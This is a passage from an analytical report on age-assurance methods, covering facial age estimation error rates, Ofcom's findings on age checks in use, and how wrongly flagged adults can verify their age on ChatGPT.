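These estimates are rough. NIST found that 10% of 15-year-olds pass at a mark of 20, compared with the 12% given here. Even so, the pattern is clear. Raising the mark from 20 to 25 makes a 17-year-old about eleven times less likely to pass, but it also raises the failure rate of 22-year-olds from about one in five to nearly three in four. Nearly every 18-year-old fails at a mark of 25, so adults who have just turned 18 need to appeal with a document instead of a scan.

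Yoti's own failure rates for a threshold of 20, which Rescorla reports on Educated Guesswork, fall just as steeply with age. Its software rejects more than a third of 18-year-olds but only 0.12% of 30-year-olds.

Comparing two vendors at the same challenge age can mislead. At 25, Yoti's algorithm fails 9.2% of adults aged 18 to 71 in NIST's test and Regula's fails 12.6%, but Yoti's also passes more minors. To limit the share of 17-year-olds who pass to 5%, Regula's needs a challenge age of 23 and Yoti's needs 26. Interpolating between NIST's figures suggests that Regula's would then fail about 9% of adults and Yoti's about 11%.

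NIST's weighted pass rates for minors call for caution because the weighting appears to be backwards. Hanaoka and colleagues say they give older minors more weight, assuming that 60% of 17-year-olds but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past a check. However, their printed formula and their results give younger minors more weight. Yoti's weighted rate of 1.6% at a challenge age of 25 matches its rates for single years only if 14-year-olds get 64% of the weight and 17-year-olds get 3%. With the weights described in the text, the rate would be 5.4%. The fall from 4.8% to 0.1% between challenge ages of 22 and 31 therefore mainly reflects results for 14-year-olds, and it makes the check look safer for 17-year-olds than it is.

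### Sex, region of birth and skin tone

Hanaoka and colleagues found that most algorithms pass more girls than boys. They compared people born in East and West Africa, Eastern Europe, and East, South and South-East Asia. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds who passed a challenge age of 25 on application photographs, for two algorithms and three of the regions.

| Born in | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys | Regula, girls | Regula, boys |
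|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 11% | 1.2% | 7% | 0.3% |
| East Asia | 12% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Eastern Europe | 5% | 0.6% | 2% | 0% |

Some of these groups are small, and the figures for East African girls have a margin of error of two or three percentage points. For Yoti's algorithm, the gap between the sexes is much larger than that margin. Even with an age threshold that looks strict on average, one in nine East African girls passes as an adult.

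The same bias helps adults pass. Regula's algorithm passes 46% of 22-year-old women born in West Africa and 11% of 22-year-old men born in East Asia. At 25, 24% of the women and 56% of the men fail. When the software overestimates a group's ages, it misses more minors and restricts fewer adults in that group, so calling the software "less accurate" for a group does not specify which error its members face.

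NIST used country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity and left out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. It did not measure skin tone. The usual scale, the Fitzpatrick types, describes how easily skin burns, and photographs show skin colour unreliably because lighting and camera settings affect how it looks. Hanaoka and colleagues also argue that software responds to many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows.

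Rescorla and colleagues state that accuracy is higher for people with lighter skin. NIST's results are by region, so they cannot directly confirm this, and they are mixed. Regula's algorithm wrongly passes West African girls most often, which is consistent with the claim. But one Dermalog algorithm passed 31% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe and 11% of those born in East Africa. Because the pattern depends on the product, a chatbot company would have to test the one it uses on people similar to its users. Vendors can also narrow these gaps. The May 2026 update showed smaller errors for East African men and women in Innovatrics' latest algorithm, according to Biometric Update.

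### Why one scan cannot enforce limits at both 16 and 18

Some services may have to treat under-16s, 16- and 17-year-olds, and adults differently. Australia, for example, has set a minimum age of 16 for social media. Rescorla argues in his post on Educated Guesswork that face scans are not suited to enforcing limits at both 16 and 18, because they cannot reliably separate ages less than two years apart.

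If errors follow a bell curve with no bias in either direction and a mean absolute error of 1.1 years, the figure Yoti reports, someone who is exactly 17, the middle of the 16-to-18 band, has a 53% chance of an estimate within that band. The other 47% splits equally between estimates under 16 and estimates of 18 or over. With a mean absolute error of two years, typical of the better algorithms on NIST's visa photographs, the chance of an estimate in the right band falls to 31%.

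Adding a safety margin to each age limit wrongly rejects more of the people between the limits. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the challenge ages each algorithm needs. Regula's needs a challenge age of 21 to hold the pass rate for 15-year-olds to 5%, and 23 to do the same for 17-year-olds. A service using both would keep most children out of the wrong tier, but a challenge age of 21 passes only about one 16-year-old in ten. The rest would be legally entitled to the middle tier but would need another kind of evidence to enter it, and many people of that age have no identity document.

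In the October 2024 results, Yoti's algorithm correctly placed 57% of 13- to 16-year-olds in that age band and wrongly placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in it, according to Biometric Update. Checking a single age limit is easier than recognising a band with an upper and a lower limit, because a company can put its whole margin on one side and use documents to check the adults who fail.

### What the tests leave out

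Persona, which runs the check that a wrongly flagged ChatGPT user takes, is not among the 20 developers in NIST's August 2025 edition, so the August results do not measure that check. Persona may use another developer's software, or a later edition may include it.

Officials took the photographs used in NIST's tests, and the people in them had no reason to try to look older. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises, make-up or fake images, or live sessions in which a user can try again. They did test the effect of glasses, comparing 16,677 pairs of border photographs that showed the same person with and without them, from 9,181 people aged 14 to 36. One Dermalog algorithm and one from Incode gave higher ages to people wearing glasses, while algorithms from Neurotechnology and Unissey tended to underestimate their ages. A teenager who puts on glasses could therefore be more or less likely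 to pass an age check, depending on the vendor.

Rescorla and colleagues expect many users near the age threshold to pass if they retry often enough. In the Australian trial, 25% of 17-year-olds passed a threshold of 18. If errors were purely random, 58% would pass within three tries. A provider could limit attempts by keeping records of who has failed, but those records would be mostly about children.

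A user can also show the camera something other than their own face. Discord's check asked for several facial expressions to prove that a live person was present, and somebody passed it by holding up a screen showing a video game character with controllable expressions. Other attackers feed the software a fake video in place of the camera's. Rescorla and colleagues say stopping this requires devices whose hardware the provider can verify, in practice iPhones and many Android phones. That would exclude people who use a chatbot in a web browser.

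The tests also leave out anyone who never submits a photograph because they lack a camera, refuse on privacy or religious grounds, or give up halfway. On NIST's images, most algorithms returned an age almost every time, although Jumio's failed to process more than 4% of border photographs. People with visible facial differences may get unreliable estimates, and there is little data on how often this happens. If one in ten wrongly flagged adults never takes the scan, and the scan correctly passes 95% of those who do, then 14.5% of wrongly flagged adults stay in teen mode, almost three times the 5% error rate that a laboratory test would report.

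## What regulators found when they examined age checks in use

Laboratory tests show what age-checking software can do, but not how services set it up or who takes the check. The UK's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to report on how age checks work in practice and lets it demand data from companies. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) is the full report behind its July conclusion that services should not rely on inference alone. It covers 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, but no chatbots.

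In December 2025, Ofcom demanded data up to the end of November. It does not name the companies in most of its findings, and it says the 32 services are not representative of their sectors. Most of the evidence comes from the first six months after July 25, 2025, when the Act's duties to protect children took effect.

### What 69 million checks can and cannot show

The 32 services completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The true total is probably higher because some services sent incomplete data. Checks peaked in August and then fell gradually, probably because many services stored each user's result and did not ask again.

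Ofcom's total of 69 million covers active checks, such as face scans and document checks. It leaves out age inference, the kind of check that ChatGPT runs on its users in the background. Inference models estimate every user's age, often repeatedly, and Ofcom thought that including them would distort the count.

On average, 57.8% of users who completed an active check between July and November were assessed as 18 or over, or as older than the service's challenge age. The other 42.2% were a mixture of minors, adults whom the check misjudged and adults between 18 and the challenge age. Ofcom could not tell how many of them later passed a second check. The 57.8% appears to be an average of the services' own percentages. If so, a small service counts as much as a large one, and multiplying 57.8% by 69 million would not give the number of adults.

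Nor does 57.8% measure accuracy, because it depends on who took the checks:

share who pass = adult pass rate × (1 − prevalence) + minor pass rate × prevalence

The table below assumes that 5% of minors pass and works out how many adults must have failed to produce the 57.8%.

| Minors among those who took the check | Adults who failed the first check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 29% |
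| 40% | 7% |

A check that turns away more than a third of adults could have the same pass rate as one that turns away one in fourteen. Ofcom found that pass rates varied widely between types of service and between methods, and it says the mix of users is one likely reason. It advises services to investigate if their pass rate is unusually high or low. A sudden change on one service could be a sign of a fault, but comparing the pass rates of two services is a poor way to tell which has the better check.

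### How services set up their checks

Twenty-nine of the 32 services used facial age estimation. Just under two-thirds of these applied a challenge age, most often 21 and never above 25. Four of the five social media services that relied on active checks had no challenge age, nor did most of the dating services. Two pornography services used some software that returned only a yes or no on whether the user had reached the legal age.

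Without a challenge age, even accurate software lets many older teenagers through, as Yoti's did in the Australian trial. Ofcom wants these services to add a challenge age or, where that is technically impossible, show that another method works equally well.

Most services had done more to stop people from showing the camera a photograph or recording. Of the 29, 25 said they used liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Two others used video selfies, which Ofcom counts as a form of liveness detection, and the remaining two were considering it.

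Services knew little about how well their checks worked on their own users. Many relied on their vendors' tests or on certificates, and few could show that they had tested their checks systematically under real conditions. Most did not routinely repeat a check once a user had passed, so a minor who passed by mistake would usually keep access.

Only six services gave Ofcom the number of appeals they had upheld. Upheld appeals are one of the few direct counts of wrongly restricted adults, but they give only a minimum because some adults never appeal. Fifteen services said that staff could review a decision, and 15 let users try another method. Two services only let users repeat the method they had failed, which is little help if the software misjudges someone every time. With so little data on appeals, Ofcom could not estimate how many adults the checks had wrongly turned away.

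### How Ofcom tested age inference

Four of the nine social media services used age inference as their first layer of protection after asking users for their age. Each had built its own model. All four could ask for a face scan, a document or another active check when the model was unsure or a user's behaviour did not fit their stated age. Ofcom did not run these models on accounts whose owners' ages it knew. It compared two totals:

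1. It asked each service how many users received its child protections and took this as the number whom the service believed to be children.
2. It made its own estimate of how many children used each service by combining several sources.
3. It compared the two figures and let each service explain its data and approach.

The services' figures did not consistently match Ofcom's estimates, and some were consistently lower. Ofcom concluded that some services may have missed a significant proportion of their child users. It did not publish the figures or name the services. In a separate statement in July, Ofcom said that TikTok was under investigation, but the report does not identify TikTok as one of these services.

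The main caveat is that some of the gap may consist of children who use a service without logging in, because Ofcom's estimates included logged-out users while the services generally counted only accounts. Two of the four services said they keep sensitive or harmful material from everyone who is logged out. If so, logged-out children on those services were protected even though the model did not detect them.

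Even a perfect count of children would not give an error rate, because some protected accounts belong to adults placed there by mistake. Suppose Ofcom estimates that a service has 2 million child users, and the service has 20 million adult account holders and protects 1.5 million accounts. The table shows the share of children with accounts whom the service could be protecting.

| Adults wrongly given child protections | All 2 million children have accounts | 300,000 of the children use the service logged out |
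|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 88% |
| 1% (200,000) | 65% | 76% |
| 2% (400,000) | 55% | 65% |

The comparison also cannot distinguish children the model detected from children who gave a child's age themselves. In the 2024 survey for Ofcom, 22% of children had an adult age on their profiles. At that rate, a service that protected only users who gave a child's age would cover about 78% of children, so it could reach the 75% in the table's top left cell even if its inference model detected nobody.

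Ofcom expects a service that relies on age inference to protect every user it has not yet determined to be an adult, including those who say they are over 18. Such a service would protect some adults as well as children, so the number of accounts it protects should be higher than the number of children using it. Children with two accounts would raise the total further. If the total is well below a reasonable estimate of child users, the service is probably missing many of them, though nobody can say how many.

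The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has also examined how companies use age inference. According to Ofcom, the ICO does not think inference is currently effective at keeping underage users off services unsuitable for them. It accepts that inference can help find under-13s who have got past a robust check, provided the company can show that its model works.

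### Dating apps and pornography sites

Dating apps are a simpler case because they are meant to exclude everyone under 18. Ipsos, a research company, found that 12% of UK internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps in May 2025, before the duties took effect. The figure was again 12% in December, after checks had begun. Visitors averaged between one and four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got past the check.

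The survey included only 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December. If these had been simple random samples, the margin of error on the change would be about seven percentage points in either direction, so the checks could have cut teenage use by half without the survey detecting it. Ofcom collected the data before the apps began adding challenge ages and liveness detection, so the result comes from weak checks and may not apply to better ones.

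The apps' own data looked more reassuring. Fewer than 0.04% of users who completed a check between July and November were later identified as under 18, through reports from other users or automated detection. Ofcom notes that this could mean either that few minors got in or that the apps rarely found those who did. If 1% of these users had been minors who got through, the apps would have found fewer than one in 25 of them.

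Ofcom found stronger signs of success on pornography sites. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it used software to monitor the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14. During 28 days of monitoring, 8% of the children visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Five children visited pornography sites both before and after the checks began, and their visits to Pornhub, which had added a check, fell from 122 to eight.

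Children could still find sites without checks. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the earlier study but 25 different pornography sites in the later one. Nearly half of the 257 sites the group visited had no age check. Ofcom concluded that checks work on individual sites when services follow its guidance, but do not yet work across the sector.

Traffic data are harder to interpret. The estimated number of daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the duties took effect, though some of the apparent fall may reflect people using VPNs. Ofcom could not separate children from adults in these figures. If a tenth of visitors had been minors, losing all of them would explain less than a third of the fall, and most of those who left would have been adults. A fall in traffic therefore cannot be used to count the minors kept out.

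### Whether children saw less harmful content

Ofcom also surveyed children aged 11 to 17 about what they had seen online in the previous four weeks. In March and April 2025, before the duties took effect, 70% recalled at least one piece of harmful content, such as material about self-harm, bullying or violence. In November and December, 73% did. About 1,400 children took part in the first survey and 1,600 in the second, so the three-point rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a fall.

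On another survey question, however, the share of children who had seen or heard something online that they considered inappropriate and that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Children may have seen as much harmful content as before but found less of it upsetting, or the two questions may have measured different things.

Neither result measures the accuracy of age checks. Ofcom gives several possible reasons why exposure did not fall. The checks may misjudge children's ages, or children may get round them or see harmful material before any protection applies. A service can also identify a child correctly but fail to recognise a harmful post, or its recommendation system can keep showing such posts. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether exposure would have risen without the checks.

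Many children may not have encountered the changes. In a separate survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, 56% had noticed some change online since July, but only 11% said they had lost access to something they used before, and 16% said they saw less upsetting or inappropriate material. The Act requires highly effective age checks on social media only where a service permits the most harmful kinds of content. A service that bans such content can meet this duty without checking users' ages, even if its moderators miss some of it.

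### How often children get round the checks

Children can avoid a check entirely, for instance with a VPN, or pass it dishonestly. The estimated number of daily VPN users in the UK rose from 1.2 million before July 25, 2025 to 2.2 million in Ofcom's latest data, but these figures do not show users' ages or why they used a VPN. In March 2026, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people.

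Internet Matters, a British charity, found in May 2026 that only 7% of children who had bypassed an age check had done so with a VPN, so VPNs may not be the main problem. Ofcom notes that some children use an adult's account or ask an adult to complete the check for them. Better age estimation would not stop this, because the face being checked would be an adult's.

Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 16% said they knew how to get round a highly effective age check, but only 5% said they had done so in the past year. Ofcom warns that children may not admit to it. If only half of those surveyed had encountered such a check, the rate among those who had would be 10%. That figure would not include teenagers who took a face scan honestly and passed because the software overestimated their age.

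Ofcom considers circumvention low on present evidence but has no reliable data on its scale. The Age Verification Providers Association told the regulator that attempts to deceive the checks usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. The association's members sell those safeguards, but Ofcom itself found that some services lacked liveness detection.

### Checks at 16

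The UK government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the largest social media platforms from March 2027, and it asked Ofcom which checks could enforce such a limit. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, published on October 29, 2026, lists four methods that the regulator considers capable of being highly effective: matching a photo ID to a live image, confirming age through a bank, using a digital identity service, and estimating age from a face. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) explains that credit cards, mobile network records and email-based checks, which Ofcom accepts at 18, are not on the list because they can only show that somebody is an adult.

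Facial age estimation has a margin of error of a few years, so Ofcom suggests backing it up with a second method. Geist (2026) notes in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* that all four methods therefore depend on photo ID, either directly or as the backup. Ofcom estimates that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID. The UK has roughly 1.6 million people of that age, so the other 6% would be about 100,000 teenagers.

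According to *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks* (Jackson, 2026), Ofcom will monitor circumvention and publish a report within 12 months of the ban taking effect.

Australia already has a ban for under-16s, but its rules make it an imperfect guide to the British one. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that Australian platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s out, but cannot rely on the age users give or compel anyone to show government ID. They therefore have more reason to use face scans and inference. According to Ofcom's initial response to the UK proposal, as summarised in CMS's *The UK social media ban for children*, the Australian evidence did not yet show that the inference models many platforms use could enforce a ban at 16 effectively while protecting privacy.

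### How far the findings apply to chatbots

Ofcom's July and October 2026 reports do not audit any chatbot's age checks. The July sample has no category for chatbots, and the October assessment covers social media. Ofcom's November 2026 research, presented as a study of how children and adults use chatbots, does not replace an audit.

The general doubts about age inference on social media also apply to ChatGPT, but the error rates do not. A social network can see whom its users follow and what they watch, which ChatGPT cannot. Ofcom found that performance varied even among the four social media services, so a result for one of them would be weak evidence about ChatGPT.

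Ofcom's method would be easier to apply to chatbots. The regulator could ask OpenAI how many British accounts are in teen mode and compare that number with survey estimates of how many minors use ChatGPT. The caveat about logged-out users would also apply, because ChatGPT does not require an account. A count higher than the survey estimates would not by itself show that the checks work, because the extra accounts could belong to adults placed in teen mode.

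The findings on active checks bear most directly on the selfie that restricted adults can send to Persona. A laboratory test of Persona's software would not show which pass mark OpenAI uses or whether it allows retries, and companies using similar technology in Ofcom's sample made very different choices. The five social media services that checked age only when users wanted restricted material are also a rough precedent for the trade association's proposal to check chatbot users when a conversation becomes risky. As intended, only a small proportion of their users completed a check, so the services learned little about the ages of the rest.

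The results for dating and pornography services apply better to chatbots that bar minors from their main feature, as Character.AI does, than to chatbots that give minors a restricted version, as ChatGPT does. A VPN is less useful against a check that applies to an account regardless of where its owner appears to be, although a minor could still get past the check with an adult's account.

Chatbot companies could probably afford to offer active checks, based on Ofcom's cost figures. The median cost to the services Ofcom examined was about £0.06 per check, and most paid no more than £0.10. At £0.06 per check, it would cost £2.7 million to check the 45 million adults wrongly restricted in the earlier model of a service with a billion accounts, and £60 million to check every account once. Fallback checks would add to this, and OpenAI's price may differ. Building a system in-house can cost more.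 Two companies reported costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of pounds a year worldwide.

The UK's plans may soon bring some chatbots closer to Ofcom's existing work. According to Orrick, the plans cover romantic AI companions as well as the social media ban. If the final rules set an age limit for these companions, Ofcom's objection that age inference works only after a child has signed up would fully apply.

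## Adults and older teenagers who are wrongly restricted

Ofcom could not count the adults whom age checks wrongly turn away, but tests, surveys and one experiment show which adults are most at risk with each method. Face scans mostly fail people who have just turned 18, document checks fail people of any age who have no document, and age inference fails adults who use a service the way teenagers do.

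### Who each method turns away

Face scans with a challenge age of 20 hardly ever fail adults over 30, but document checks wrongly restrict some of them. According to Eric Rescorla's post on Educated Guesswork, around 9% of American adults and over a third of 18-year-olds have no valid driving licence. Some of these people have a passport or another identity card. The University of Maryland estimates that 2.6 million Americans, about 1% of adults, have no government identity document, so a service that accepts several kinds of document will turn away far fewer people than one that accepts only licences.

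Nobody has published a breakdown of the adults whom age inference mistakes for minors. TechRadar suggests that ChatGPT is more likely to flag people as minors if they have new accounts, use it late at night or ask about topics that interest teenagers. By the same logic, it could flag teachers, private tutors and parents who help with homework. Chigrinuk, in *What YouTube’s AI “Age Estimator” Gets Wrong*, imagines a parent who puts on cartoons for a child, then searches for advice about gender identity and gets only filtered results. This hypothetical example shows how a shared account can mislead a system that judges age from viewing history.

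### Rejection rates across a whole service

Rescorla's post compares face scans with ID checks by the share of a site's adult users each would reject. He counts every adult without a licence as rejected by the ID check. His reason is that the service wanted to tell adults from minors and turned away an adult, even if the check itself arguably made no mistake because the person never took it.

The calculation has three steps:

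1. For face scans, he took failure rates that Yoti supplied for adults aged 18 to 30 at a challenge age of 20. He assumed that the rate at 30, 0.12%, also applied to everyone older.
2. For ID checks, he used US Federal Highway Administration figures on who holds a driving licence.
3. He weighted both sets of rates by the age mix of each site's visitors, using figures from the web traffic firm Similarweb and from Pornhub, and assumed an even spread of ages within each bracket.

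ID checks would wrongly reject 11.3% of adults on Facebook, compared with 6.9% for face scans. On Pornhub, whose audience is younger, each method would wrongly reject 13.5% of adults. The ID rate rises less between the sites than the face-scan rate because people without licences are spread across all ages.

The most suitable age mix for a chatbot is Similarweb's estimate for ChatGPT, which uses the same six age brackets. According to that estimate, as reproduced by DemandSage, 23.3% of ChatGPT's adult users are between 18 and 24, about halfway between Facebook's 15.5% and Pornhub's 31%. Interpolating between Rescorla's two results gives a wrong rejection rate of about 10% for face scans and 12% for ID checks.

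Similarweb's age mix is a better guide to the number of people in each age group than OpenAI's own data, which point to a younger audience. People aged 18 to 24 sent 30.3% of adults' messages in March 2026, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by Thrive Agency (2026). But OpenAI's figures count messages and cover only users who stated their age (*Signals individual data*, 2026). Someone who sends 50 messages a day counts 50 times as much as someone who sends one.

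| Audience | Share of adults aged 18 to 24 | Face scan, challenge age 20 | ID check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 15.5% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| ChatGPT, by visitors | 23.3% | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| ChatGPT, by messages | 30.3% | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| Pornhub | 31% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The ID column is based on American rates of licence holding, but fewer than one in five of ChatGPT's visitors are in the United States. The age mix of users also varies by country. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI says 18 to 24-year-olds account for nearly 50% of ChatGPT usage*). If half of a service's adult users were aged 18 to 24, face scans would wrongly reject about 22% of its adult users.

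The face-scan column also has a weakness. Rescorla's totals imply that the scan fails about 43% of people aged 18 to 24, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that its error rate above the age of 20 is trivial. If it failed nobody over 20, it would have to fail every 18-, 19- and 20-year-old to reach 43% of an evenly spread bracket. The failure rates estimated earlier for Regula's algorithm at the same challenge age average about 32% across the bracket, which would lower the ChatGPT figure from 10% to about 8%. But Yoti's software failed more than half of 18-year-olds in the Australian trial even with a pass mark of 18, so 43% may be about right.

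All these figures are for a check that every user takes, but ChatGPT offers the scan only to people it treats as minors. The adults among them are probably young. At a challenge age of 20, between a third and two-fifths of the adults under 25 might fail the scan.

### When one check backs up another

A fallback sequence rejects only the adults who fail every check in it. Rescorla writes that face scans and licence checks each reject more than a third of 18-year-olds, and that roughly a fifth would fail both if the two kinds of failure were independent. The table illustrates this with 1,000 people aged 18, of whom 500 fail the scan and 400 have no licence. These rates are invented but fit his description.

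| Overlap between the two groups | Fail the scan only | Lack a licence only | Fail both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best case) | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Independent | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Complete (worst case) | 100 | 0 | 400 |

In the best case, every 18-year-old who fails the scan has a licence. In the worst case, nobody without a licence passes the scan, so offering it doesn't help people who lack a document. Rescorla thinks the middle row is the most realistic.

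A sequence of checks helps older adults much more. Almost everyone over 30 passes the scan, so it hardly matters whether they have a licence. For ChatGPT's age mix, the two checks together would reject about 2% of adults if the failures were independent, compared with 10% or 12% for either check alone. In the worst case they would reject between 5% and 6%. The 2% estimate is slightly too low because it uses average failure rates for the whole age bracket, and both rates are highest at 18.

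Some people will fail both checks for the same reason. A document check usually compares the photograph on the ID with a live picture of the user, so it doesn't help someone who keeps their face covered for religious reasons or whose facial difference confuses the software. A third method helps only if it works for people who fail the first two. Checking bank records is accurate, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Briefing Slides* (2026), but a significant share of adults have no bank account. Banks generally ask for identification to open an account, so many people without documents will have no account either. The services in Ofcom's sample offered three methods on average, but that average is a poor guide to how many people they reached unless the methods failed different people.

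### Older teenagers

When the limit is 18, a 17-year-old in teen mode is correctly restricted. But under a limit of 16, like the one the UK plans for social media, 16- and 17-year-olds can be wrongly restricted too. They have to prove their age, and they have fewer ways of doing so than adults. Rescorla and colleagues expect that a parent's consent or declaration will often be the most practical option for people under 18, although it is hard to verify that the adult giving consent is really the parent.

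Backing up a face scan with photo ID works reasonably well in Britain, where Ofcom estimates that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have such ID, but the scan contributes little. Regula's algorithm needs a challenge age of 21 to keep out most 15-year-olds, and at that setting only about one 16-year-old in ten passes. If passing the scan is unrelated to owning ID, 5.4% of 16-year-olds fail both checks, compared with 6% who would fail an ID check alone.

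Adults using these platforms will face the same checks, but Jackson reports that services may offer them three more methods. Some people with existing accounts may be exempt if the service already holds reliable evidence that they are old enough. That exemption would mainly help long-standing users, so it is unlikely to help a teenager who has just turned 16.

### Correcting a mistake on ChatGPT

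OpenAI's help page describes how a wrongly restricted adult can verify their age. The user finds the age category in the account settings and selects "Verify age", which starts a check run by Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. The ID must be valid and show the user's full name, date of birth and photograph, but the user may cover the ID number. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, sometimes after a short delay.

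Where a selfie is enough to verify age, a 40-year-old with no ID will almost certainly pass. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and ID, the same person could be unable to verify their age.

Age verification is not open to every account, and the button for it can appear by mistake, so OpenAI tells users to check whether they are eligible by signing in through a web browser and opening the verification page. If Persona's process starts, the account is eligible. An adult who has been in teen mode from the start, for instance because they mistyped their birth year at signup, can't edit the date and may not be offered the check.

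Verification can also confirm a mistake. OpenAI says it may keep or restore teen protections if the result suggests that the user is a minor, which is a risk for a young-looking 19-year-old who sends only a selfie. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* adds that the verification option does not appear on accounts whose age is already verified. The article does not explain whether a wrong estimate from a selfie counts as verified. If it does, the user would have to contact OpenAI to correct the error.

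OpenAI has sometimes corrected an age by hand. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in November 2025, two months before the official rollout, that free and paying users were receiving notices that they might be under 18. One subscriber replied to the email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI changed their age without asking for ID. Another asked why paying by credit card was not enough to prove their age. Card payments are weaker evidence than an old Google account because a parent may be paying for a child's subscription. TechRadar warned in January 2026 that even long-time subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could be wrongly flagged.

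### How many adults complete a check

OpenAI has not said how many wrongly flagged adults start or finish verification. Ofcom's total of 69 million checks covers only completed ones, so it does not show how many people gave up. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*. They recruited 1,635 American adults through online advertisements, supposedly for a study of romantic films with adult content. Before participants could watch any clips, a fictitious company called AgeGuardian asked them to prove their age. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven versions of the check and recorded whether they completed it. The software only pretended to upload pictures.

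| Check | Adults who completed it |
|---|---|
| Ticking a box to confirm their age | 99% |
| Age estimate based on an email address | 86% |
| Face scan | 51% |
| Photograph of government ID | 23% |
| Photograph of government ID, with privacy reassurances | 24% to 27% |
| Photograph of government ID plus a live face check | 18% |

Each version had about 230 participants, so the 51% has a margin of error of about six points, much smaller than the differences between the main methods. Promising to use the data only for age verification made no significant difference, with or without a promise to delete it afterwards. In *User (Non-)Compliance with Age Verification*, Cranor, Lin and colleagues report that participants asked about their discomfort most often said they distrusted AgeGuardian or such companies in general. Others feared that somebody could misuse an uploaded ID or link it to what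 they watched.

These rates may not apply to ChatGPT. Participants were dealing with an unknown company and gave up only some film clips by refusing, whereas ChatGPT users may want full access to a service they use every day. That would make them more willing to verify, but they can also keep using ChatGPT in teen mode without verifying, which gives them less reason to do so. The sample was also unusual, since 84% of participants came from Reddit, where many of the complaints about ChatGPT's checks appeared.

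Refusals to take the selfie check could easily matter more than technical errors. Suppose that ChatGPT wrongly flags 1,000 adults under 25 and that 51% of them take the check. If a third of those 510 fail, 340 leave teen mode straight away. About 131 of the 170 who fail have a driving licence, going by the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 that Rescorla's totals imply, and they could leave by showing it. In total, 471 would leave and 529 would stay restricted. Of those 529, 490 never sent a selfie and 39 failed the check and had no licence. Among 1,000 wrongly flagged adults over 40, about 510 would leave. That is everyone who takes the check, so a more accurate scan could not raise the number.

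### What a wrong flag costs

The direct harm is losing whatever teen mode withholds, such as romantic or violent role play and frank discussion of some sensitive subjects. This could make the service much less useful to a novelist or someone researching an eating disorder. OpenAI's plan to contact the parents of suicidal minors, or the authorities, could also apply to an adult misclassified as a minor.

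Adults who want to correct the mistake have to hand over personal data. According to the help page, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI never receives the images, though it does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. In January, TechRadar reported that Persona passed back only a yes or no, so either OpenAI now collects slightly more than it did then or that description was incomplete. Rescorla and colleagues note that with most age checks, no technical barrier stops the checking company and the service from matching up what they know, so the user has to trust both. Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, a study of three US states, examined how Yoti's checks work and found that information could reach companies the user never deals with directly.

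Prompt deletion limits the damage from a single break-in. A company that keeps images for seven days holds about 2% of a year's images at any moment. By contrast, the 70,000 identity documents exposed in the Discord breach came from a supplier that was still holding them. Deletion protects people less when an intruder stays in the system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance* reports that Sumsub, an age-check vendor, disclosed in February that attackers had got in during July 2024, 18 months before the company noticed. An intruder with continuous access for that long could copy each image before it was deleted. The paper does not say what the Sumsub attackers took.

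Some adults would rather leave ChatGPT than verify their age. PiunikaWeb found many paying subscribers threatening to move to Gemini or Claude, and one Reddit user quoted by TechRadar said they would cancel and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Nobody has published figures on how many left. Those who move to Claude risk losing their accounts if Anthropic also mistakes them for minors.

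OpenAI responds that the account stays active and that people in teen mode can still use ChatGPT to learn, create and ask questions. Someone who mainly wants help with spreadsheets or recipes may notice little difference, and some free users may even prefer these accounts because OpenAI shows no adverts on them. Most adults who do mind can permanently lift the restriction by taking one selfie.

This works well for adults who are able and willing to verify, but it does not help those whose accounts lack the option, and about half of the adults in the experiment declined the check. OpenAI could reach more of them by also accepting email-based age estimation, which had an 86% completion rate in the experiment. Ofcom lists it among the methods capable of being highly effective for an age threshold of 18. It would also formalise what OpenAI did by hand for the subscriber with the old Google account.

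## Weighing missed minors against restricted adults

ChatGPT's reported miss rate of 12% would leave 12 million minors in the ordinary version of a service with a billion accounts, but that number doesn't show how much harm the misses do. Most minors probably come to no harm in the ordinary version, and some come to harm in teen mode. What a miss costs is the difference between the two:

harm from missed minors = number of missed minors × (yearly risk in the ordinary version − yearly risk in teen mode)

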